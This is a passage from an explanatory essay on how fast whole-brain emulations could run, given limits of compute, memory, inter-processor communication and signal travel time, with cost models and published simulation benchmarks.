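The detailed scenario may still be too simple for an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a very realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments, and that neither of their scenarios includes glia or the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions. Their models also omit the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an upload without such changes to be "a severely confused mind", unable to remember anything new. The 2026 essay estimates that adding these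 changes would only roughly double the arithmetic and the memory, because most of them are slow and the computer can update them less often.

Other changes would reduce the computing power needed. A conventional simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and most synapses are idle at any moment. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike in one step. By the essay's estimate, this saves about 80,000 operations a second per synapse, leaving roughly 100. Sandberg and Bostrom had been sceptical of this method because a neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds, and so would need updating almost constantly. Their objection applies to neurons but not to synapses. In the essay's calculation, the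 neurons still require 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the total falls about 40-fold in the best case, or between 10- and 50-fold allowing for uncertainty.

At that point memory becomes the main constraint. The state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory even when the synapse is inactive, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The essay estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as its central figure. This assumes that the upload could do without many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) also gives 20,000 GPUs for a human, and about 20 for a mouse.

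### The ceiling on speed

Let R be the number of operations a second that one upload needs in real time. N uploads running at speed k need N × k × R. This can't exceed H, the number of operations that the available hardware can usefully perform each second, so

k ≤ H / (N × R).

If a cluster performs 10²¹ operations a second and uses all of them to run one upload, the ceiling is k = 1,000 when R is 10¹⁸. If R is 10²², the ceiling is 0.1, and a day of the upload's life takes at least ten days. If R is 10²⁵, the ceiling is 0.0001, and a day takes at least 27 years.

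R should also include a body and surroundings for the upload, but they add very little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what even a spiking-network brain needs. Both requirements grow in proportion to k, so this ratio is the same at any speed. Hal Finney's fear that a fast upload would have to live in a cartoon therefore seems minor, at least for anyone with enough hardware to run the brain.

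The word "usefully" in the definition of H matters because a brain simulation can't use most of an AI chip's peak speed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 H100s in 2024, at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Most of that comes from circuits that can only multiply large, dense tables of numbers. AI models spend most of their time on such multiplications, but a brain simulation consists of scattered small updates and has to use the chip's general-purpose circuits. These perform 67 trillion operations a second per chip at ordinary precision, so Colossus could perform about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for an upload, about a fifteenth of its peak.

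The 2026 essay uses a projection from the forecast *AI 2027* that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At the same rate per chip, that stock could perform 2.7 × 10²¹ operations a second. The table gives the ceiling on k for a single upload.

| Need in real time (R) | Colossus in 2024 | A cluster of 10²¹ | All AI chips, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
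| 10¹⁸ (spiking network) | 6.7 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ (detailed scenario of 2025) | 0.5 | 71 | 190 |
| 10²² (electrophysiology) | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁵ (metabolome) | 0.0000007 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

xAI planned to double Colossus within months, which would double every figure in its column. No plausible expansion would move the bottom row anywhere near real time. If uploads need that much detail, the people who expect them to be short of hardware are right, and would be right for decades. If a spiking network is enough, a company with one large cluster could run an upload several times faster than a person now, if it had one to run.

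These are upper limits. No simulation keeps all its processors busy all the time, and the processors also have to exchange data, which in practice slows large simulations far more than arithmetic does.

The N uploads must also all fit in memory. By the essay's central estimate, the world's chips could hold 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026, or 20 if uploads got 1% of the chips. But the 20,000 chips that one upload needs for memory have more processing power than it needs to run in real time. Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and update them in about 11 microseconds. Real time allows 100 microseconds per update, so arithmetic alone would allow a speed of almost k = 9. After allowing for synapses and communication, the essay puts the maximum at about k = 5.

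That estimate may be too high. An AI model wrote most of the essay's appendices, and in one of them the saving from lower-precision arithmetic appears twice, once as fewer operations and again as faster chips. Counting it once, and using the essay's central allowance for overheads, leaves a ceiling of about k = 2. Either way, hardware with barely enough memory to hold an upload would probably have enough arithmetic capacity to run it somewhat faster than a person.

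### Which obstacle falls last

The argument that scarce hardware would make uploads slow *at first* depends on hardware being the last obstacle overcome. The other obstacles are scanning, which means reading out how a particular brain is wired, and what the 2026 essay calls functionalization, which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change.

If hardware is the last obstacle to uploading, the first uploads will probably run slower than real time. In the trends Sandberg and Bostrom examined, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so someone willing to run an upload at a tenth of real time could start about that much earlier than someone who insisted on full speed. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time. Most simulations of their day ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than biology, but they attributed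 this to researchers building models to fit the computers they had and waiting as long for results as was convenient. They thought computing limits would restrict how long an early emulation ran more than how fast. A small budget might then buy a short, fast run. But a researcher who has to simulate a whole human brain can't shrink the model to fit the computer, and if no existing computer is big enough, renting one for less time won't help.

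If scans or models arrive last, the speed of the first uploads depends on how long after the hardware they arrive. Suppose computing power per dollar grows tenfold every g years, and the missing scan or model arrives D years after real-time operation becomes affordable. The same money then buys a speed of k = 10^(D/g) times real time. A ten-year delay gives a speed between 37 and 500 times real time, depending on which of the two trends holds.

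However, arithmetic is the part of a computer that has improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues find that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold in the same time. Over ten years, that is a 243-fold increase in processing speed but only about a 10-fold increase in memory speed. A faster upload has to read and write its synapses more often, so if memory traffic limits its speed, waiting ten years would make it only about 10 times faster.

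For small animals, the remaining obstacle is a lack of measurements, not hardware. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. A crawling worm twists and swings its head too fast for microscopes to follow individual cells, and the best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes in immobilised worms. With the missing data, a single H100 could run a worm at up to about k = 44,000 in the detailed scenario, and a fly at up to k = 15.

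People in the field expect something similar for larger brains. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms." Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, is the late 2040s, but he thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to combine data from many brains and resemble no one in particular, so an upload of a specific person would come later. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, according to the 2026 essay, and nobody yet makes that kind in such numbers.

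By 2048, 22 years of growth at the slower of Sandberg and Bostrom's two rates would make computing about 2,700 times cheaper. A cluster that cost as much as Colossus could then run an upload at up to k = 1,300 in the detailed scenario of 2025, and at about k = 1.8 if the upload needed full electrophysiology. At the metabolome level, it would still be hundreds of times slower than real time. The trend could easily end before then. If it continues and uploads arrive that late, early uploads would have more than enough hardware at every level of detail except the most demanding, which would greatly weaken the "at first" in the argument.

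The owners of spare chips would still have other uses for them. The 2026 essay notes that the 20,000 H100s needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At rental prices of about $2 per chip per hour, the upload would cost $40,000 an hour. H in the formula is therefore the hardware that somebody is willing to pay to run uploads on, which may be a small part of what exists.

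### What each extra bit of speed costs

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Robin Hanson worked out the speeds that uploads would find worth paying for. An upload needs processors and memory. Running it twice as fast takes about twice as much processing, and so costs about twice as much, but it needs no more memory because it is still only one mind. If memory costs m dollars an hour and processing costs c dollars an hour in real time, an hour of clock time at speed k costs

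m + c × k.

Suppose memory costs $1 an hour (m) and processing at real-time speed costs $100 an hour (c). Running in real time then costs $101 an hour, and slowing to half speed cuts this to $51. At one hundredth of real time (k = 0.01), memory and processing cost $1 each, so halving the speed again saves only 50 cents out of $2. At k = 0.0001, halving the speed saves half a cent. Slowing down stops being worthwhile at around k = m/c, where the two costs are equal.

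Hanson wanted this figure to find out how slow the slowest uploads would be. Using estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity and the prices of the time, he put it between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, one second of experience would take more than 300 years.

The result is very different for the 20,000-chip upload. A GPU packages memory and processors together, so the upload has to rent all of the chips to hold its synapses, however slowly it runs. Slowing it down from k = 5 to k = 1 would save almost nothing in rent and would raise the cost of each hour of its experience from $8,000 to $40,000. With such chips, slowing an upload down stops being worthwhile while it is still running faster than a human. Hanson's very slow uploads would need different hardware, perhaps cheap disks that stored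 each mind and fast chips that ran it for a short burst every few years.

At the other end, costs eventually rise faster than speed. As long as an upload gets faster by spreading its work over more processors, twice the speed costs about twice as much. Once the work won't divide any further, the processors themselves have to run faster. In the early estimates of Hanson's mentioned above, their heat then rises with the square of their speed, and somebody has to pay for the electricity and for the cooling. This adds a term e × k² to the hourly cost, where e is small. Dividing everything by k gives the cost of an hour of the upload's own time:

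m/k + c + e × k.

The total is lowest when the first and last terms are equal, at k = √(m/e). With memory at $100 an hour and e at one cent, the cheapest speed is 100 times human speed. Different prices would give 3 or 30,000. The calculation gives no special reason to expect k = 1, so if uploads do settle near human speed, the cause will have to be something other than the price of hardware.

### Speed, copies or detail

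Even if all available chips were used for uploads, the hardware's owners would still have to choose between running one upload fast, running many copies, and simulating the same brain in more detail. Simulating more detail would use all the chips without making anyone think faster.

Spare hardware would probably go toward making an upload more detailed before making it faster. The 2026 essay argues that small errors in the rules for how synapses change could act on an upload like a drug. Sleeping pills, antidepressants and even differences in a single gene measurably alter how people think or feel, and an upload with slightly wrong rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". Speeding up such a mind would be pointless, so its makers would presumably use the hardware to refine the model until it behaved properly. This could take a lot of hardware, since moving from a spiking network to electrophysiology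 would use up a 10,000-fold surplus. But the need for more detail ends once the upload is good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the same piece of brain at several levels of detail and comparing the results to find where further detail stops making a difference.

The formula for k treats speed and copies as interchangeable, since doubling N has the same effect as doubling k, but extra copies need more memory. Five copies of the 20,000-chip upload need 100,000 chips, because their synapses will soon differ and each copy has to store its own. One upload at k = 5 might manage with the original 20,000. When memory is scarce, an owner therefore gets more thinking per chip from one fast upload than from several slow ones. Memory has also grown more slowly than processing power. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, supercomputers' processing power grew by a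 factor of about 42,000, but their memory by only 540. If that continues, machines with just enough memory for an upload will have increasing processing power to spare for running it faster, though they will still have to move the data fast enough to use it.

Making copies becomes the better choice once the first upload can't run any faster. The 2026 essay takes this view of the upload it describes, which at k = 5 is fast enough to be useful but not to replace a large group.

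Some hardware would add little however people used it. The matrix-multiplying circuits that provide most of an AI chip's advertised computing power would sit idle. Neuromorphic machines are closer to what an upload needs, but each suits only certain models of the neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to the event-driven way these machines work. Hala Point, built from Intel's neuromorphic chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these machines to hold as many neurons as a human brain, and about 1,300 to hold as many synapses.

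Adding slow processors can even make an upload run slower. An upload might run on 1,000 identical fast processors, all of which must finish one step before any can begin the next. Suppose its owner adds 1,000 processors that are a tenth as fast and divides the neurons equally among all 2,000. Each processor then has half as much work as the fast ones had before. The fast processors finish in half the time, but the slow ones take five times as long as a whole step used to take, so the upload runs at a fifth of its former speed. If each slow processor instead gets a tenth of a fast one's share, the upload speeds up by 10% at best. Longer delays between so many machines could easily cancel that gain, so an owner who cared about speed would do better to leave the slow processors off.

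## How do bandwidth and synchronisation limit a mind spread over many processors?

Processors simulating a brain have to stop regularly and exchange lists of the neurons that have fired, because a neuron on one processor may connect to neurons on many others. Estimates of total hardware leave out the time this takes, since they simply add up the work of separate processors. As an upload speeds up, these exchanges take a larger share of the time, and eventually they limit its speed in a way that extra processors cannot overcome.

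### One step of a simulation

Large simulators usually divide the neurons among the processors and repeat the same cycle for each short interval of brain time:

1. Each processor updates its own neurons and notes which ones fire.
2. It gathers these spikes into messages, which need to contain little more than a number for each neuron that fired.
3. The processors exchange the messages over the network.
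4. Each processor waits for the last message it needs, delivers the spikes to its own neurons and starts on the next interval.

The processors do not have to do all this at every time step. A spike takes time to reach the next neuron, and the delay varies between connections. Let d be the shortest delay between neurons on different processors. Nothing that happens on one processor can affect another until d has passed, so each can simulate that much brain time on its own before it needs data from the others.

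At speedup k, this interval lasts only d/k of clock time, and the exchange has to fit inside it. If an exchange takes time x, then

k ≤ d / x.

With d = 1 ms and x = 10 microseconds (µs), k cannot exceed 100. Adding processors shortens the updating but not the exchange. Suppose that 1,000 processors need 1 ms of clock time to update a whole brain by 1 ms:

| Processors | Updating | Exchange | Total for 1 ms of brain time | k |
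|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 µs | 10 µs | 1,010 µs | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 µs | 10 µs | 110 µs | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 10 µs | 10 µs | 20 µs | 50 |
| 1 million | 1 µs | 10 µs | 11 µs | 91 |
| 10 million | 0.1 µs | 10 µs | 10.1 µs | 99 |

Going from 100,000 processors to 10 million multiplies the hardware by 100 and only doubles the speed.

The limit is lower if the model has shorter delays. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, simulated a patch of cortex in which the shortest delay was 0.1 ms. With an exchange time of 10 µs, such a model could not run faster than k = 10.

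A faster network raises the limit. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A message takes 1.07 µs to make one hop across its network. If an exchange took only one hop, k could reach about 930 with d = 1 ms, or 93 with d = 0.1 ms. Real exchanges take longer because each processor has to reach thousands of others.

Most spikes are less urgent than the shortest delay suggests. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, messages had an average of 76 steps to arrive, although the most urgent had only one. Their software sends the urgent messages first, then sends later ones early if it has time. The receiving processor holds these until they are due, so the result stays the same. This lets much of the communication happen while the processors are computing.

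An upload's designers could also put neurons with very short delays between them on the same processor. These are mostly close neighbours in the brain. If all messages between processors then had at least 5 ms to arrive, the limit in the example above would rise from 100 to 500.

Because every processor waits for the slowest one, occasional delays matter more in a larger machine. Suppose each processor has a one in 10,000 chance of finishing late in any interval, perhaps because an unusual number of its neurons fired. A machine with 100 processors then runs late in about one interval in 100, while a machine with 100,000 runs late in nearly every interval.

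### How much data the spikes produce

A message about a spike has to identify the neuron that fired. To give each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits, since 36 bits allow only 69 billion numbers. If each neuron fires once a second, the spikes produce

86 billion × 37 bits = 3.2 terabits a second,

and k times as much at speedup k. This is a modest amount for a supercomputer. LineShine consists of separate computers called nodes, each with network links that carry 1.6 terabits a second. Spread over the 18,432 nodes that Feng and colleagues used, the spikes would take up only about one nine-thousandth of that capacity.

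However, this counts each spike once, and a spike usually has to go to many places. Feng and colleagues divided their simulated brain among 294,912 processes (separately running parts of the program), with 16 on each node. The average process sent spikes to about 19,000 others. If every spike had to go to that many, one spike per neuron per second would produce 3.3 terabits of traffic a second per node, twice what the links can carry. That would limit the simulation to about k = 0.5, or k = 0.07 at seven spikes per second. If processes on the same node could share one copy of each message, traffic might fall by up to 16 times, and the limit at one spike per second might rise to k = 8. These figures are rough, but they show that speed depends far more on the number of copies than on the number of spikes.

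*A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts the traffic of a simulated human brain at over a terabit a second in one passage and at petabytes a second, thousands of times more, in another. The two figures may differ because the first counts each spike once and the second counts a separate copy for each synapse. With the paper's assumption of about 1,000 synapses per neuron, the 3.2 terabits a second would become 3,200 terabits, or 0.4 petabytes. If each neuron fired seven times a second instead of once, the traffic would be 2.8 petabytes a second.

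Small messages also waste network capacity. According to Feng and colleagues, network links typically approach full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes, while the average message in their simulation was 357 bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. The simulator therefore sends messages in several hops and bundles those that share the next hop. This routing and bundling, together with early sending, made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods.

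Congestion is another problem. Du and colleagues, who simulated 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs, describe it as a main cause of delay. Some neurons send spikes to far more places than others, and if eight GPUs all send data to a ninth at once, its link may be overloaded. They found that spreading traffic evenly reduced delays more than minimising total traffic did. Every processor has to wait for the busiest link, so reducing traffic on the other links doesn't save time.

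Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), on a platform for simulating the human brain, also identifies memory and communication as the bottlenecks, rather than computation. The problem is likely to get worse, since Zanichelli and colleagues find that bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, even more slowly than memory bandwidth. If this bandwidth limits an upload's speed, a decade of growth at that rate would make the upload only about 5 times faster.

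### Does every processor need every spike?

How soon communication limits an upload's speed depends on how much of the brain each processor needs data from. In the worst case, every processor needs every spike. Suppose that an upload running in real time needs 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data a second, and that each node supplies 10 units of both. One node can then run the upload in real time. Running it twice as fast takes two nodes, each receiving 2 units of data a second. Running it ten times as fast takes ten nodes, each receiving 10 units, which is the most its connection can carry, so adding more nodes would not increase the speed. If the nodes shared a single 10-unit connection, running at k times real time would require it to carry k units to each of k nodes, so k could not exceed the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

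Signals in a brain travel along fibres at limited speeds and must pass through the tissue between their start and their destination. Engineers could therefore divide a simulated brain into small cubes and give each cube its own node. Each node would then need to exchange data only with the nodes for the six neighbouring cubes, and signals to distant regions would pass from cube to cube.

Local wiring raises the limit on k from 10 to 1,000 but doesn't remove it, because a cube's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume. At k = 1,000, the upload in the example needs 1,000 nodes, and each cube has a thousandth of the brain's volume but a hundredth of its surface. Signals cross that surface 1,000 times as often, so each node has to handle 10 times as much data as the single node did at k = 1, which again uses up its whole connection.

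Latency would probably limit the upload's speed sooner. A fast nerve fibre carries a signal across the brain in about 1 ms, and with 1,000 cubes the signal makes about ten hops on the way. At k = 1,000, the ten hops would have to take no more than 1 µs in total, but a single hop on a network like LineShine's takes longer than that. Using fewer, larger cubes reduces the number of hops, and the two requirements meet at about k = 170.

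Real brains lie between the two extremes. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used brain scans of one of the researchers to build a model with 86 billion neurons. The scans divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks, and fewer than 1% of all pairs of blocks had any direct connection. A node therefore doesn't need every spike. But in the model's cortex, only about two in seven of a neuron's connections were within its own block. The rest led to other blocks, some of them far away, so spikes from six neighbours aren't enough either.

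Careful placement of the neurons can reduce the traffic further. Lu and colleagues grouped neurons on GPUs by how they communicate, instead of filling each GPU's memory in turn, and cut the traffic on the busiest connection by up to about half. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than truly local wiring would give.

### Measured speeds

Small networks already run faster than real time. Kurth and colleagues simulated about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, roughly what lies below one square millimetre of cortex. They call the speed "sub-realtime", meaning that a second of brain time took less than a second of clock time. The network ran at about k = 1.4 on one computer with 128 processor cores and at k = 1.7 on two such computers. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher speeds, k = 1.5 and 1.9. Doubling the hardware therefore made the simulation only about a fifth to a quarter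 faster.

Kurth and colleagues did not find communication between the two computers to be the limit, and they expected more computers to bring further gains. Memory had a large effect. Doubling the number of cores from 32 to 64 more than doubled the speed. The speed also depended on how many cores shared a cache, a small and very fast memory close to them. With more cache per core, the cores spent less time waiting for data. Adding processors can therefore sometimes help more than expected, as long as each one adds fast memory.

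The same network, a model of a small piece of cortex, has become a standard test. In 2018, one of the fastest simulations of it on GPUs ran at about k = 0.5. SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating neurons, reached real time (k = 1) in 2019, and a GPU program reached k = 1.4 in 2021.

At human scale, the measured speeds are far lower. Lu and colleagues ran their 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. When the neurons fired about 7 times a second, simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds, so k was 0.015. At 30 spikes a second, it took 119 seconds. The simulation advanced in steps of 1 ms, and each step took at least 65 ms of clock time. To run in real time, the machine would have had to finish each step in 1 ms.

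When the neurons fired four times as often, the simulation took less than twice as long. If the relationship is roughly linear, the simulation would still take about 50 of its 65 seconds if no neuron fired. Much of the time therefore seems to go on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating the neurons and starting each exchange. Reducing the number of spike messages would speed up such a simulation by less than the traffic estimates suggest.

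Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex that shows how much more hardware detailed neurons need. It ran only 9 million neurons, though much more realistic ones, on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, or about 62 neurons per node. Feng and colleagues put about 4.7 million simple neurons on each node of LineShine.

Their own run is the largest of these, with 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and 11.2 million processor cores. They report how well it scales, but not how its speed compares with real time. *Digital Twin Brain* stated in 2023 that no existing technology could simulate a structurally realistic, nearly whole human brain faster than real time. None of the measured speeds below contradicts this.

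| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 80,000 | purpose-built neural computer | 1.0 |
| Kurth and colleagues, one computer | 80,000 | 128 cores | 1.4–1.5 |
| Kurth and colleagues, two computers | 80,000 | 256 cores | 1.7–1.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, 7 spikes a second | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 0.015 |
| Lu and colleagues, 30 spikes a second | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 0.008 |
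| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 145,728 nodes | not given |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 18,432 nodes | not given |

None of these was an upload, and an upload would be harder to run in several ways. Lu and colleagues left out learning, used simple neurons and gave most of them far fewer synapses than real neurons have. They also left out synaptic delays, which made the model less realistic and may have slowed it, because without delays every spike has to arrive by the next step.

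Feng and colleagues saved memory with a method that an upload couldn't use. The synapses in their model were random and never changed, so the computer could recreate them from a formula as needed instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. But an upload's synapses hold one person's memories, and no short formula can recreate them. An upload would need more memory, and so probably more nodes and more communication between them.

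Feng and colleagues tested how much a brain simulation sped up when they ran the same model on more nodes. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain simulation ran about 3.8 times as fast, and each core still had about 7,700 neurons. A simulation of half a brain sped up almost as well at first, but the last doubling of nodes, which left about 3,800 neurons on each core, made it only about 50% faster. The gain shrank because the processors on this machine now finished their updates too soon to hide the time spent on communication.

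A chip with a physical circuit for each neuron can be much faster. On BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, analogue circuits run about 1,000 times faster than the neurons they imitate. But each chip has only 512 of these circuits, so a human brain would need about 168 million chips. A network spread over many chips would also have to exchange its spikes 1,000 times faster than a brain does. If the shortest delay between neurons in the brain is 1 ms, each exchange would have to finish within 1 µs, slightly less than a single hop takes on LineShine. Fast artificial neurons make the communication problem harder, unless engineers can fit the whole network into a much smaller space.

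### Can a machine have too many processors?

János Végh, a Hungarian computing researcher, thinks communication limits brain simulation much more severely. In *How Deep the Machine Learning Can Be* (2020), he argues that conventional parallel computers have a largest useful size, beyond which adding processors makes them slower. One processor has to organise the work and contact the others while they wait. This takes a tiny share of the time, f, but f grows with the number of processors, N, because there are more of them to contact.

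A simple formula shows why this matters. For large N, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about N / (1 + fN). If f stays the same, the speedup levels off at 1/f. If f grows in proportion to N, so that f = cN, the speedup becomes

N / (1 + cN²).

The amount of work N processors can do together rises to a peak at N = 1/√c and then falls. Végh guessed that the peak was slightly below 10 million processors with the technology of the time. If it were at exactly 10 million, c would be 10⁻¹⁴. Ten million processors would then do the work of 5 million, and 20 million would do the work of only 4 million.

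Végh expected brain simulation to hit the limit especially early because it needs so much communication. Simulators commonly synchronise once per millisecond of brain time, while a processor's clock cycle lasts about a nanosecond, a millionth as long. The processors work separately between these moments and then all send their results at once, so messages queue and processors sit idle. Végh blamed this for SpiNNaker using less than 1% of its planned capacity. *Do we know the operating principles of our computers* (Végh and Berki, 2020) lists SpiNNaker among the failures of large-scale computing.

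Comparing a millisecond with a nanosecond is misleading for an upload because the millisecond is brain time. A simulator that doesn't have to keep to real time can move on as soon as the last spikes have arrived. At a speedup of k = 100, it would synchronise every 10 µs of clock time. The effect of synchronisation depends on how long each exchange takes compared with the computing between exchanges, which the millisecond alone does not determine.

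The measurements are also evidence against a peak at 10 million processors. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of cores from 2.8 million to 11.2 million, they got 94% of the ideal gain. Their machine avoids the problem Végh describes because no single processor has to contact all the others for every exchange. Messages pass through intermediate stops, and the cores are grouped into a much smaller number of nodes. Végh notes that grouping processors helps, and that direct connections between cores had allowed one earlier supercomputer to use 10 million of them. Végh's figure of 10 million is best understood as a limit for one way of organising a computer.

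SpiNNaker may have fallen well short of its planned size, but it was the first machine in the comparison by Kurth and colleagues to run the 80,000-neuron network in real time.

Végh is more convincing when he writes that the largest supercomputers reach only about 1% of their peak performance on realistic tasks. The nodes that Feng and colleagues used have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and their simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or 1.1% of that. Synchronisation is only part of the reason. Feng and colleagues found that memory was the main limit on delivering spikes to neurons, because the computer has to fetch scattered pieces of data and does very little arithmetic with each. Still, an estimate of an upload's speed based on a supercomputer's peak performance could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

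Végh and Berki propose a different kind of machine, in which neighbouring processors connect directly and a hierarchy of shared links carries messages over longer distances. This resembles dividing the brain into cubes, with extra connections for the long fibres. This design would reduce queuing, but distant parts of the brain would still have to wait for each other.

### What AI systems show

Companies that build AI systems face similar limits and have spent far more to overcome them. In 2023, Google showed that it could train language models on 50,944 of its own AI chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Végh and Berki's 2020 claim that training artificial neural networks stops getting faster at a few dozen processors is clearly no longer true.

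Training suits large clusters because groups of chips can process different examples separately and then combine their results. If each group has many examples, it spends most of its time computing rather than communicating. Developers can train one model at several distant sites with slow links between them by letting each site make hundreds of updates to its own copy before the sites combine their results. The copies diverge slightly between these exchanges, but the training still works.

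A language model is much more constrained when it writes an answer, because it produces text in small pieces called tokens and needs each token before it can work out the next. The calculation for each token also passes through many layers in order. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the chips that share it have to exchange results twice per layer, taking 5 µs each time. The exchanges add up to 1 ms per token, so the model can't write more than 1,000 tokens a second, however many chips it has. Well before it reached that speed, most of the extra chips would spend their time waiting.

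A single running mind is much more like the model writing an answer, because what a neuron does next depends on the spikes that have just reached it. The two halves of an upload's brain have to exchange spikes constantly, so they couldn't work separately for ten minutes and then average the results. At k = 100, they have to exchange spikes 100 times as often.

While one upload's spikes were crossing the network, the processors could update the neurons of another. Companies that run language models do something similar, serving many users at once to keep their chips busy. With enough memory to hold all the uploads and enough bandwidth for their combined traffic, this would increase the machine's throughput, but it wouldn't make any one upload run faster.

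## How far apart can the parts and sensors of a fast mind be?

No network can carry a signal faster than light. Inside a single computer hall, this limit matters less than the time that switches and software take. If the parts of a mind are in different cities, the signal's travel time can make up most of the delay, and better hardware won't reduce it much. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that communication has essentially reached its physical speed limit, while computers are still far from theirs.

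### The size limit

A process in the brain can put up with some delay between its parts and still work. Call the longest such delay τ (the Greek letter tau). At speedup k, a signal has to arrive within τ/k of clock time. If the signal travels at speed v, the parts can be no farther apart than

L = v × τ / k.

If one part has to send a question and receive the answer within τ, the limit is half as long.

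Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The table gives L for τ = 1 ms, about the time a fast nerve fibre takes to carry a signal across the brain, and for τ = 100 ms, which is closer to the time a person takes to notice something.

| Speedup | L if τ = 1 ms | L if τ = 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 200 km | 20,000 km |
| k = 1,000 | 200 m | 20 km |
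| k = 1,000,000 | 20 cm | 20 m |

The formula also gives the highest speed for a mind of a given size, k = v × τ / L. With τ at 1 ms, a mind that fills a 200-metre hall can reach k = 1,000, and one spread over a city 20 km wide can reach k = 10. A mind with parts on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart by cable, can't exceed k = 0.01. With τ at 100 ms, all these speeds are 100 times higher, so the mind that spans the Earth could just keep up with a person.

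### Why the estimates differ so much

Several people have estimated how large a mind could be and still think at human speed, and their answers range from 300 to 30,000 km. In a 1998 post to the Extropians list, John Clark reasoned that because light travels 3 million times faster than the brain's signals, it could cross a brain 600 miles (970 km) wide in the time a signal takes to cross a human one. He expected a brain much larger than that to resemble a colony of closely cooperating individuals. Clark also claimed that the 600-mile brain would think 3 million times faster than a person, but only small regions within it could be that fast, because signals would take as long to cross the whole brain as they do to cross a human one.

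Bradbury's scheme for spreading neurons through the solar system involves the same calculation, though he didn't give a number. Light travels 300 km in 1 ms, so that is the break-even distance if its travel time replaces a 1 ms delay at the synapse. For people who wanted to spread out farther, Bradbury suggested genetic changes to slow their neurons. He admitted that nobody knew how much of human thought and creativity depends on particular timings.

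Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, allowed a human-like mind 30,000 km, because a human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg (2012), in *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, gave a radius of 300 km. Both figures use the speed of light in a vacuum, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from τ, which was about 100 ms in the first case and 1 ms in the second.

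Bostrom's estimate, given in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, allows 10 ms for a message and its reply, or 5 ms each way. An electronic system could then be about 1,050 km across. That is roughly how far light travels through fibre in 5 ms. In empty space, it would travel 1,500 km.

| Estimate | τ | Size at k = 1 | Size at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
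| Sandberg, 2012 | 1 ms | 300 km (radius) | 30 cm |
| Clark, 1998 | about 3 ms | 970 km | about 1 m |
| Bostrom, from AI Impacts | 5 ms | 1,050 km | about 1 m |
| Sandberg, 1999 | 100 ms | 30,000 km | 30 m |

Delays vary between connections, so no single τ is right for a whole upload. Two regions whose signals normally take 20 ms to arrive can be 20 times farther apart than two regions that need signals within 1 ms.

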